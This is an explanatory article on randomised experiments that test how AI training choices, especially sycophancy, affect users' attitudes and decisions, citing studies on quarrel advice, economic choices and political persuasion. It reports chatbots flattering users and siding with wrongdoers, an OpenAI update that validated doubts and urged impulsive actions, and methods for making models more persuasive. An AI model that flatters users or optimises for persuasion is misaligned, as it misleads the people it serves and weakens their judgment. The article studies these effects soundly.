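# Randomised experiments on how the training of AI models changes what people think and do

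## What such an experiment has to show

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a vast body of existing text. The company that develops the model decides how it should treat users, including how readily it agrees with them, how warm its tone is, how hard it argues and how frankly it corrects mistakes. These decisions are called alignment choices. One much-studied result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the case warrants.

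Researchers now use randomised experiments to study how alignment choices affect people. A computer randomly assigns each participant to one of several groups, called arms. Each arm gets a different version of a model, and the researchers compare what people in each arm think, intend or do.

In July 2026 the journal *Science* published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, about an experiment in which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that flattering models left people surer they were in the right in a quarrel and less willing to make amends. Meng wrote that the findings "establish a causal link between model alignment strategies and downstream human behavior". That is a strong claim, because a developer's decision reaches a person's conduct only through four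 separate links:

1. A training choice changes the model's behaviour. A developer rewards answers that users like, say, and the model starts to take the user's side.
2. The model's behaviour changes the conversation. Someone who describes a quarrel hears more agreement and less about the other person's point of view.
3. The conversation changes an attitude or intention. The user comes away more certain of being right and less inclined to apologise.
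4. The attitude or intention changes what the person does. No apology follows.

An experiment usually randomises only which model or which text a participant gets. If the assignment is sound, any difference in measured outcomes between the groups comes from the difference between the models or texts, or from chance. Researchers have to infer everything else about how training affects people. They often make a model agreeable by giving it a written instruction, for example, and then have to argue separately that commercial training produces the same behaviour. Participants also steer their own conversations, so the experiment alone does not show which part of an exchange changed their minds. If the survey ends by asking what participants intend to do, the experiment has not measured what they actually do.

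Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested the effects of training more directly than most experiments do. They trained a small open model first on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments. They randomly assigned 835 people to read texts from the model after one of these three stages, texts from GPT-4, or neutral texts, on ten political questions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. The training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change, and the final stage added almost nothing. But participants read finished texts instead of conversing with a model, and the outcome was their position on a scale.

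Inferring what people will do from a change in their attitudes is risky. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) crossed five models with three kinds of conversation and measured both support for a petition and whether people signed it. Across the 15 conditions, those that changed attitudes most were not those that changed behaviour most. In a second study, of eight persuasion strategies, the correlation between the two effects was 0.18, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With only eight strategies, the study could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, there is no good reason to expect models to rank the same by their effect on actions as by their effect on attitudes.

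### How developers shape a model

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. The result, a base model, can continue a document but does not yet behave like an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer then trains the model on requests paired with good answers, written by people or by other models. In preference training, raters compare answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what raters prefer. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the comparisons to build a scoring function, called the reward, and then trains the model to score highly. Finally, the developer can write a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions ahead of the user's messages. A system prompt is quick to edit because it changes behaviour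 without changing the model.

Rewarding approval can produce agreement for a simple reason: people tend to like being agreed with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the idealised version of RLHF, the trained model gives answer *y* to request *x* with probability

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y))

where π_base is the probability before preference training, r is the reward, and β measures how hard the developer optimises. Answers with a higher reward gain probability at the expense of the others, and the gain grows with β.

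Suppose, for illustration, that a model sides with mistaken users in 40% of its answers, and raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 55% of the time. Under the standard model of such comparisons, agreement then earns about 0.2 more reward. If the two kinds of answer don't otherwise differ, the rate of agreement rises to 45% at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 83% at β = 10. A slight preference among raters can therefore make the model agree much more often. If raters reliably prefer correction, the same calculation gives a lower rate of agreement.

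Something of this sort seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It first tried to fix the problem by editing the system prompt, then restored the previous model.

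Meng's letter goes further and describes sycophancy as "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference". Later evidence makes that doubtful as a general account. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after every stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the measure closest to everyday advice, base models scored between 41% and 53%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same models scored between 74% and 84%, and preference training then changed their scores by at most four points.

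The answer also depends on what counts as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that base models already lean towards an answer suggested in the question. Dropping a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every model with further training.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how agreeable the answers were in three large collections of human comparisons. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The 55-to-45 split in the example above is a gap of ten points, so even preferences this weak could matter under hard optimisation. In the small open models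 that Yang and colleagues tested, they mostly did not. That finding and OpenAI's may well both be right, since OpenAI's account concerns a far larger commercial product and a different source of feedback.

Training, the first step in the causal chain, covers several different decisions. If a flattering model affects people, that is evidence about preference training only if preference training made the model flattering.

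### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Statisticians define a causal effect by comparing what the same person would do in two situations. Let Y(1) be what a person would do after using one chatbot, and Y(0) what the same person would do after using the other. These are the person's potential outcomes, and the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two ever happens, so nobody can observe an individual effect directly. The statistician Donald Rubin added the maxim "no causation without manipulation". *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains this to mean that one must be able to conceive of an intervention that would have brought about the outcome that did not happen. "The effect of a warm chatbot" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which chatbot it is being compared with.

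Researchers can, however, estimate an average over *n* people, the average treatment effect:

τ = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

The table below is invented. It lists both potential outcomes for eight people, something no real study could do. The outcome is the number of hours each person spends with friends in the following week.

| Person | Lonely at the start? | Hours after warm chatbot, Y(1) | Hours after plain chatbot, Y(0) | Effect | Chatbot the person would choose |
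|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 6 | 1 | +5 | Warm |
| B | Yes | 5 | 2 | +3 | Warm |
| C | Yes | 4 | 2 | +2 | Warm |
| D | Yes | 3 | 3 | 0 | Warm |
| E | No | 8 | 8 | 0 | Plain |
| F | No | 9 | 9 | 0 | Plain |
| G | No | 8 | 9 | −1 | Plain |
| H | No | 9 | 10 | −1 | Plain |

The average treatment effect is +1 hour. Suppose a researcher instead surveys users of the two products. The four lonely people have chosen the warm chatbot and average 4.5 hours a week with friends, while the other four have chosen the plain one and average 9. The warm chatbot appears to reduce its users' time with friends by 4.5 hours a week, but it actually increases it by an average of 2.5 hours. With the plain chatbot, the lonely four would have averaged 2 hours, 7 fewer than the other four. The survey combines this existing difference with the chatbot's effect, and 2.5 − 7 = −4.5. A survey of a million people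 who chose in the same way would give the same wrong estimate with a smaller margin of error.

With random assignment, loneliness no longer affects which chatbot a person uses. There are 70 ways to give four of the eight people the warm chatbot and the other four the plain one. Giving the warm chatbot to A, B, E and G yields a difference of +0.75 hours. One of the 70 assignments reproduces the survey's difference of −4.5 hours, and the opposite assignment yields +6.5. The average difference over all 70 is exactly +1 hour.

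The statistician Jerzy Neyman proved that this holds in general. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the difference between the two group means is an unbiased estimate of the average effect, provided that chance alone decides the assignment and no participant's outcome depends on which group another participant is in. Two friends who spend their evenings together could break the second condition. A researcher could also try to correct the survey by comparing only equally lonely people, but that deals only with traits the researcher has thought of and measured. *A Survey of Causal Inference Frameworks* (2022) notes that randomisation balances unobserved characteristics as well. The balance is exact only on average over possible random assignments, so a small experiment can still give a badly wrong estimate.

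The average effect can also be positive when fewer than half of the people benefit. In the table, only three of the eight people spend more time with friends because of the warm chatbot, and two spend less. Students construct another such case in an exercise in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023).

### Confidence intervals and standard deviation units

With eight people, the estimate typically misses the true effect by about two hours, twice the size of the effect. With eight hundred people of the same mix, the typical miss shrinks to about 0.2 hours. Statisticians call this typical miss the standard error and estimate it from the data. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly two standard errors below the estimate to two above it. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. An estimate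 of +1 hour from the larger experiment would have an interval of about 0.6 to 1.4 hours. In their live-chat experiment, Cheng and colleagues put the increase in people's sense of being right at 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.26. Such an interval accounts only for chance in who lands in which group, not for a badly chosen comparison or an unusual group of participants.

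Researchers can't directly compare an effect in hours with one on a seven-point scale, so they often divide each effect by the standard deviation of its outcome, which measures how much people differ from one another. In the table, hours with the plain chatbot have a standard deviation of about 3.8, so the effect of one hour is about 0.26 standard deviation units (SD). Dalmiere and colleagues found that the model with extra training on persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 SD more than the model trained on conspiracy websites alone. If attitude changes follow a bell curve, the average reader of the more persuasive model's texts moved further than about 62% of those who read the other model's texts. The later preference training added 0.03 SD. An effect in SD still depends on the people studied, because the same change in hours is larger in SD when the people in a group differ less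 from one another.

### Internal and external validity

An experiment has internal validity if the difference it reports is the effect of the assigned models on the people who took part. Random assignment is the main reason to believe that it is. External validity is the extent to which the result holds for other people, models and settings, and random assignment does not improve it. Neyman's proof extends beyond the participants only if they are a random sample of a wider population. Dalmiere and colleagues, like many others, instead recruited their participants from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies. They also used unusual models, starting with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that others had altered to refuse fewer requests and training it on conspiracy material until it would comply with an instruction to be persuasive. No company would offer such a model as a general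 assistant, so the 0.30 SD result may not hold for one that a company would offer.

Realistic conditions do not guarantee a useful answer either. Before its April 2025 update, OpenAI ran A/B tests, giving the new version of ChatGPT to some users and comparing the results with those from the old one. These users had their own reasons for using ChatGPT, and the tests seemed to indicate that they liked the new model, which may well have been true. But OpenAI tracked thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and it later concluded that these signals were not detailed enough to reveal the model's sycophancy.

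## Choosing what to compare with what

In its A/B tests, OpenAI compared a new version of ChatGPT with the old one. That was a sensible comparison for deciding whether to release an update, but it could not show whether people who take their troubles to ChatGPT would do better to ask a friend or think it over alone. Each of those questions needs a different second arm. An average treatment effect belongs to a pair of arms and can change whenever either arm does, so "the effect of sycophancy" is incomplete without a statement of what sycophancy is being compared with.

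In an invented experiment, the participants have damaged a friend's old laptop, and the repair will cost £100. Half of them lean towards paying a small share and half towards paying most of the cost. Within each half, a computer randomly assigns people to decide alone, to talk to an ordinary chatbot first, or to talk to a flattering chatbot first. Everyone then says how much they would pay.

| Arm | Average offer, people leaning towards a small share | Average offer, people leaning towards a large share | Gap |
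|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | £20 | £80 | £60 |
| Ordinary chatbot | £32 | £68 | £36 |
| Flattering chatbot | £26 | £74 | £48 |

The ordinary chatbot brings the two camps £24 closer together than they would be without advice, so it is true that AI advice moderates people. It is also true that sycophancy makes people more extreme, because the flattering chatbot leaves the camps £12 further apart than the ordinary one does. But the camps are still £12 closer together with the flattering chatbot than with no advice (−24 + 12 = −12).

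Suppose the researchers had left out the people who decide alone. They would still find, correctly, that flattery widens the gap by £12, but they would not know whether talking to the flattering chatbot was better or worse than not talking to one. If people deciding alone had been only £30 apart, both chatbots would have made people more extreme, and the difference between the chatbots would still have been £12.

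The three differences add up only because the arms contain the same mix of people and share an outcome. If one experiment compares flattery with criticism in family quarrels, and another compares advice with no advice about investments, a reader can't combine their results to learn, for any topic, how flattery compares with no advice.

### Possible second arms

Suppose the first arm is a flattering model. Researchers could set at least five things against it.

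| Second arm | What the comparison shows | A decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral model, which takes no side | What agreement adds to otherwise similar help | Whether a developer should train a model to agree less |
| A critical model, which takes the other side | How far people's views depend on the side the model takes | Whether a developer should offer a model that challenges its users |
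| The deployed default | What would change for current users | Whether a company should release an update |
| A human adviser | How the chatbot differs from the person it might replace | Whether someone should ask a chatbot or a friend |
| No advice | Whether asking the chatbot changes anything | Whether a school or a regulator should restrict its use |

Comparing an agreeable model with a critical one gives the strongest contrast, so researchers can detect an effect with fewer participants, but the result mixes the effects of agreement and criticism. A neutral model would separate them, but people may take a reply that doesn't object as approval. The deployed default is the natural choice for a company, though defaults change. Researchers who used "ChatGPT" as the comparison in late April 2025 could have ended up with either of two very different models.

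"A human adviser" is vaguer still, since a sister, a newspaper columnist and a stranger on the internet will give different advice about the same quarrel. Even "no advice" needs a description, because people who chat for three minutes spend three more minutes on the problem than people who go straight to a decision, unless the researchers give the second group something else to do.

### How often models side with the user

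Before running any experiment on people, Cheng and colleagues compared AI models with people. They gave 11,587 texts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The texts included 3,027 requests for personal advice and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users judge who is in the wrong. The researchers used only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The remaining 6,560 texts were statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

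According to the abstract, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but the paper's figures show that this is a difference in percentage points. Human answers to the requests for advice endorsed the user 39% of the time. A rate 49% higher would be 58%, but the models' rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged 87%. The paper's bar chart gives each model's difference from the human baseline, and those differences average 48 points. In relative terms, the models endorsed the user 123% more often than people did.

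The headline 49 looks like an average of the results for the three sets of texts (48, 51 and 47), which measure different things. The 48, for the advice questions, is the gap in percentage points between how often the models and humans affirmed people. The 51 is how often the models sided with the Reddit authors, and the human rate there is zero because the researchers had chosen posts that the forum condemned. The 47 is how often the models endorsed the harmful actions, with no human rate to subtract. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* kept the ambiguous wording, reporting that on the advice questions the models affirmed people "48 percent more than humans did". Readers who took this as a relative increase would have underestimated the difference.

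The gap between models and people also depends on which answers are counted. Cheng and colleagues left out answers that took no explicit position, because their human checkers could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. That removed between 57% and 86% of each model's answers to the requests for advice, and 68% of the human answers. When all answers are counted, people explicitly endorsed the user 12% of the time and the models 25% on average. The gap shrinks from 48 percentage points to 13, but the ratio hardly changes, so "about twice as often" is a safer summary than any of the percentages.

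In a letter quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng objects to the standard of comparison, arguing that highly rated comments and expert answers "may not adequately capture the dynamics of real-world social interactions". Meng adds that people flatter one another too. The objection has some force because, for all but 39 of the 3,027 requests, the human answer was a Reddit comment that other users had rated highly. Strangers lose nothing by being blunt, and the people voting may enjoy seeing someone else treated bluntly. A friend who will see the person again might well agree more often.

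In their reply to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect. People use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider, and expect a different amount of agreement from each. Cheng and colleagues' own baseline fits the neutral outsider, and they report that the findings held when they used online crowdworkers' judgments instead. They leave open whether friends and relatives would differ from the models by more or by less.

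Both sides are right, because they are asking different questions. The comparison is useful for deciding whether to consult a chatbot or post on Reddit, but much less useful for deciding whether to consult a chatbot or a sister. The dispute has little bearing on the effects that Cheng and colleagues later measured in their experiments, because every participant read replies written by a model.

### Affirming against disapproving replies

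In two of the three experiments, studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts. In one post, a man tells his relatives at his brother's Christmas gathering that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife has had a miscarriage. The forum had judged against all four posters, while GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants read either GPT-4o's own reply or a version that the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite to side against the poster, using the human commenter's arguments. They then wrote a message to the other person in the story and answered questions as if the quarrel were theirs.

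Study 2a, with 804 participants, also varied the tone of the replies, so that some sounded like a close friend and others like a machine. In study 2b, with 801 participants, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. In study 3, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it live with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers used the system prompt to instruct the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" in one arm and as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" in the other. In both arms, they also instructed it to use a polite and empathic tone and not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about it.

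The table gives the difference between the affirming and disapproving arms, with 95% confidence intervals. Trust is measured on a scale from 0 to 7 and everything else on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Study 2a | Study 2b | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
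| Quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

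Willingness to repair is the average of three answers, about apologising, doing something to make things better and changing something about oneself. These answers measure intentions, but the messages that participants wrote to the other person fit the pattern, as 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply and 50% after an affirming one. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author detectably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants in study 2b trusted the integrity of a reply 1.09 points more when they thought a person had written it, but it did not detectably sway them more.

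The side a model takes clearly affects how people see a quarrel, but it is much less clear that flattery changed their views. According to the paper's title, sycophantic AI *decreases* prosocial intentions, and showing a decrease requires knowing what people would have intended without the conversation. In study 3, people rated themselves at about 5.2 for being in the right after the affirming conversation and about 4.2 after the disapproving one. If they would have given themselves 4.2 without any conversation, affirmation accounts for the whole difference. If they would have given themselves 5.2, affirmation had no effect, and the experiment shows that a disapproving chatbot makes people less sure of themselves and more willing to apologise. Their rating without a conversation could also lie between those two figures or outside that range.

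Cheng and colleagues list the lack of a neutral arm as a limitation. They had found that people often read "neutral" replies as implicit approval, which is a fair reason to leave such replies out. It also suggests that a neutral arm might have produced results close to those of the affirming arm, in which case the disapproval would have caused much of the one-point difference.

The same doubt applies to the transcripts. The affirming chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its answers, while the disapproving one mentioned it much more often. The researchers suggest that flattery narrows people's attention to themselves, but it is just as possible that criticism widens it. They also warn that uncritical affirmation could leave people worse off than if they had never sought advice, although testing this would require a group that received no advice.

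How far the result applies to real products depends on which arm they resemble. In studies 2a and 2b, GPT-4o wrote the affirming replies without being told to flatter, so that arm is directly linked to a real product. But the researchers had picked four quarrels in which GPT-4o disagreed with the forum. When they asked all 11 models for a bare verdict on the 2,000 condemned posts, the models sided with the poster in only about half. In the other half, the models agreed with the forum, so swapping one verdict for the other would have changed little. The average effect of consulting such a model instead of the forum, over all quarrels of this kind, is therefore probably smaller than the effects in the table.

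Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 each conversation from study 3 up to a given point, without the special instructions, and collected the next answer. Both models endorsed the user at rates much closer to those in the affirming arm than in the disapproving arm, and in places almost identical to the affirming arm's. This suggests that the experiment compared roughly what people get today with a model that takes the other side. But a model given several affirming answers under its own name may simply keep affirming, and two models can endorse the user equally often while differing in what else they bring up. Also, no participant talked to the default models.

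### The default chatbot as an arm of its own

Braden Hall and William Hart avoided the replay problem by giving some participants an unmodified model. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes their experiment, which appeared online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each of the 438 participants chose a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or an unmodified popular model.

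People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed answers, which Hall and Hart took as a sign of harder thinking. The default chatbot was similar to the validating one on liking, enjoyment and signs of thought. This result and the replayed conversations both indicate that, on personal matters, a challenging model would be a bigger change from current products than a validating one.

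"Much like" is hard to interpret without the confidence intervals, which Lee does not give. If Hall and Hart split the participants evenly, each arm had about 146 people, and the 95% interval around a difference between two arms would extend about 0.23 SD either way. The experiment could therefore miss a modest difference between the default and the validating chatbot. As Lee points out, it also did not measure whether anyone made a better decision. Like Cheng and colleagues' work, it had no group deciding without a chatbot, so comparing the three chatbots can show that people think harder with a challenging chatbot than with the default, but not whether the default makes them think less than they would on their own.

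### People who decide alone

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included that last group in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a pool of 30. They took the pool from earlier work in economics so that they could not pick convenient cases. Participants decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, divided money between savings and an investment fund, estimated a tax bill, or said how far they supported a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Most of the decisions affected their earnings.

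For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. The computer then randomly assigned them to decide straight away, to chat with a default chatbot first, or to chat with a more sycophantic one first. Every participant went through each arm at least three times. The default chatbot had a system prompt that imitated ordinary consumer products. The more sycophantic one had the same prompt plus an instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning. Half of the conversations ran on GPT-4o and half on GPT-5.2. Each lasted about three minutes and began with a ready-made message, which participants could edit, stating which way they leaned.

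The outcome is the one in the laptop example, the gap between people who lean in opposite directions. Conlon and Schwardmann estimated it with the equation

Choice = α + β₀·LeanUp + β₁·T·LeanUp + β₂·T·LeanDown + error

in which LeanUp is 1 for people leaning towards the higher option and 0 for the rest, LeanDown is the reverse, and T is 1 for people who chatted. Without a chat, the average choice is α among people leaning down and α + β₀ among people leaning up, so the gap is β₀. A chat moves the first group by β₂ and the second by β₁. The gap therefore changes by β₁ − β₂, and a negative result means that the two camps have moved closer together.

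With the default chatbot, people leaning up moved down by 0.113 SD and people leaning down moved up by 0.103 SD, so the gap between them narrowed by 0.216 SD (interval roughly 0.15 to 0.28). The gap was 1.03 SD among people who decided alone, so the chat removed about a fifth of it. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap narrowed by only 0.033 SD, which is indistinguishable from no change. The difference between the two chatbots, 0.18 SD, is far too large to attribute to chance.

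As in the laptop example, advice from the default chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings, and extra sycophancy kept them closer to those leanings than the default did. The real sycophantic chatbot cancelled nearly all of this moderating effect, more than the invented one did. But it did not detectably make people more extreme than they would have been without a chat.

The default chatbot also tended to favour what the user was already leaning towards. Conlon and Schwardmann listed possible considerations for each task, such as a good hourly wage as a reason to take on more work, and had another model check which of them the chatbot raised in each conversation. The user's leaning was supported by 62% of the considerations the default raised, and by 77% of those the more sycophantic version raised. To compare the default with other products, the researchers sent the same opening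 messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the default, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. The 0.216 is therefore the better guide to current products, while the 0.033 describes something that companies could build but had not.

Few researchers predicted this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the set-up to 249 experts, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and asked for forecasts. About 85% correctly expected the default chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82% expected it to push the two camps further apart, and only 10% predicted as much convergence as the experiment found. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that they may have encouraged this mistake by bringing up sycophancy just before asking for the forecast. Even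 so, many of the experts seem to have overlooked that a chatbot which favours the user's side need not move the user further to that side. More than a third of the considerations the default chatbot raised were opposing ones, and people who decide alone hear no opposing considerations from anyone.

Confusion among people who used the chatbot can't be the main explanation for the 0.216. It would also narrow the gap, since random answers don't depend on which way someone leans, but people who had talked to the default were more accurate, by 0.12 SD, on tasks with a correct answer. The scoring of three of the 30 tasks matters more. These tasks offered only two options, so someone leaning towards one could hardly move further in that direction. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choice in those tasks with how certain people were that it was right, the estimate fell from 0.207 SD (adjusting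 for person and task) to 0.134 SD. The default seems to have brought people somewhat closer together, but how much depends noticeably on how one treats those three tasks.

The estimate pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and it differed little between moral and other decisions, or between tasks with and without a correct answer. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users expect some flattery and discount it, so only flattery beyond what they are used to affects them. If they are right, the effect of a more flattering model would fade as users got used to it, but a single session of about an hour can't show whether that happens.

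These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, although the two papers leave very different impressions of sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the quarrel experiments cannot identify the effect of talking to an AI compared with deciding without one. The papers also study different kinds of decision. Few people's sense of who they are depends on how they divide money between a savings account and a fund, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may work more strongly when a decision does affect self-image. A default chatbot might make someone's investments less extreme and still make them more convinced they are right in a personal quarrel. To find out, researchers would need to run the quarrel experiment with one group that talks to a default chatbot and another that talks to nobody.

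The choice of arms even affects whether people seem to want flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to an affirming chatbot than to a disapproving one, and concluded that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy. Hall and Hart found much the same when they compared validation with challenge. But when Conlon and Schwardmann compared extra sycophancy with the default, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that difference could be due to chance. People seem to prefer agreement to opposition, but not to want more agreement than they already get. These results are some evidence that a company could lose users by making its default more critical, but no evidence that it would gain users by adding flattery.

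## Making models that differ in the intended way

Conlon and Schwardmann made their more sycophantic chatbot by giving an ordinary chatbot one extra instruction, rather than by training it to flatter people. The way researchers build the models they compare affects what they can conclude about training.

| How researchers make the arms | What they need | How precisely it acts | What the result says about a training choice |
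|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed written replies | A few texts | Exactly, but only for replies written in advance | What such a reply does to a reader, whatever produced it |
| System prompts | A written instruction and almost any model | Only as well as the model follows it | What a behaviour does, if training would produce the same behaviour |
| Different commercial models | Access to both | Not at all, since the models may differ in many ways | What all the differences do together |
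| Fine-tuning or preference training | Training data, computing power and a model they can train | As well as the data capture the property | What this training does to this model |
| Steering vectors | A model whose internal values they can change | With finely adjustable strength, though other behaviours change too | What a behaviour does at different strengths |

### Fixed written replies

Cheng and colleagues needed only 16 fixed texts for their experiment, one for each combination of four imagined quarrels, two verdicts and two tones. The researchers could read every text in advance, and participants could not change what the model said. Using fixed texts is the easiest way to control what people see, but participants don't have a conversation with the model.

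That omission can matter a lot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from GPT-4o and others talked to the model. The conversation moved attitudes 2.94 points further on a 100-point scale, making it 41% more persuasive than the message. With GPT-4.5, conversation was 52% more persuasive. Conversations in these experiments lasted nine minutes on average, so people who talked to a model probably also met more arguments.

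Fixed texts don't always have a smaller effect than live chats. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, written replies had about twice the effect of live chats on people's sense of being right. But the readers imagined themselves in a stranger's quarrel, while the people who chatted discussed one of their own, and opinions about an imagined quarrel may be easier to change.

### System prompts and the two-step neutral arm

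A system prompt takes minutes to write and works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain. It also keeps the underlying model the same in every arm. An experiment that uses one gives a company direct evidence about whether to add the same instruction to its product, but only indirect evidence about how to train a model.

Prompts are better at adding agreement than at removing it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, wanted to compare a sycophantic model with one that took no side. They used the same version of GPT-4o throughout, with identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. Since models lean towards agreement anyway, leaving out the instruction to agree would not have produced a neutral arm. They therefore made each neutral reply in two steps:

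1. GPT-4o wrote a reply under a system prompt that said nothing about which side to take.
2. A second model call removed any validating or affirming language that remained, and the participant saw the edited version.

If the first reply was "You're right to be annoyed. You could tell your flatmate now, or wait until the weekend," the second step would delete the opening sentence and keep the advice. For a challenging arm, the researchers kept the neutral system prompt and added a hidden exchange to the conversation, in which a user asks the model to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning.

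Ibrahim and colleagues could attribute a difference, such as lower satisfaction with real-world social interactions, to the added affirmation because they included a neutral arm, which Cheng and colleagues did not. But editing can't remove everything people take as approval, such as practical help with a dubious plan. The neutral model also differs from products that lean towards agreement, so the comparison does not show what would happen if a company made its current default more sycophantic.

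### Commercial models and models trained for the experiment

Researchers can also assign people to different existing products, which is realistic but rarely isolates one property. To test whether larger models are more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same training in conversation, using 100,000 example dialogues. Persuasion rose by 1.83 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power behind the model. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the increase was 0.32 points and indistinguishable from zero. Differences in the companies' training could easily have hidden the effect of size.

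The largest experiment so far to vary training itself consisted of three studies, in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues to 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, usually talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

In the second study, the researchers tried to make two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 more persuasive in two ways. First, they fine-tuned the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. Second, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. During a conversation, the Llama model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, the predictor scored them, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. Some participants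 talked to a model with neither addition, some to a model with one, and some to a model with both.

Choosing the replies predicted to be most persuasive added 2.32 points. Fine-tuning added 0.26, which could easily be due to chance. For the smaller Llama model, choosing replies raised the total effect from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

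The method that worked changed which of the conversational model's replies people saw and left the model itself unchanged. Preference training also favours replies with a high predicted score, but it does so by changing the model, so the 2.32 points are indirect evidence about what preference training would do.

Dalmiere and colleagues found the opposite pattern: fine-tuning on persuasive arguments made their model more persuasive, and preference training added almost nothing. The two results need not conflict. Dalmiere and colleagues started with a model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites, which had more room to improve at arguing than one already trained for conversation. Their preference data also consisted of stronger and weaker arguments, while Hackenburg and colleagues trained their predictor on measured changes in people's attitudes. The effects of fine-tuning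 and preference training depend on the data and on what the model could already do.

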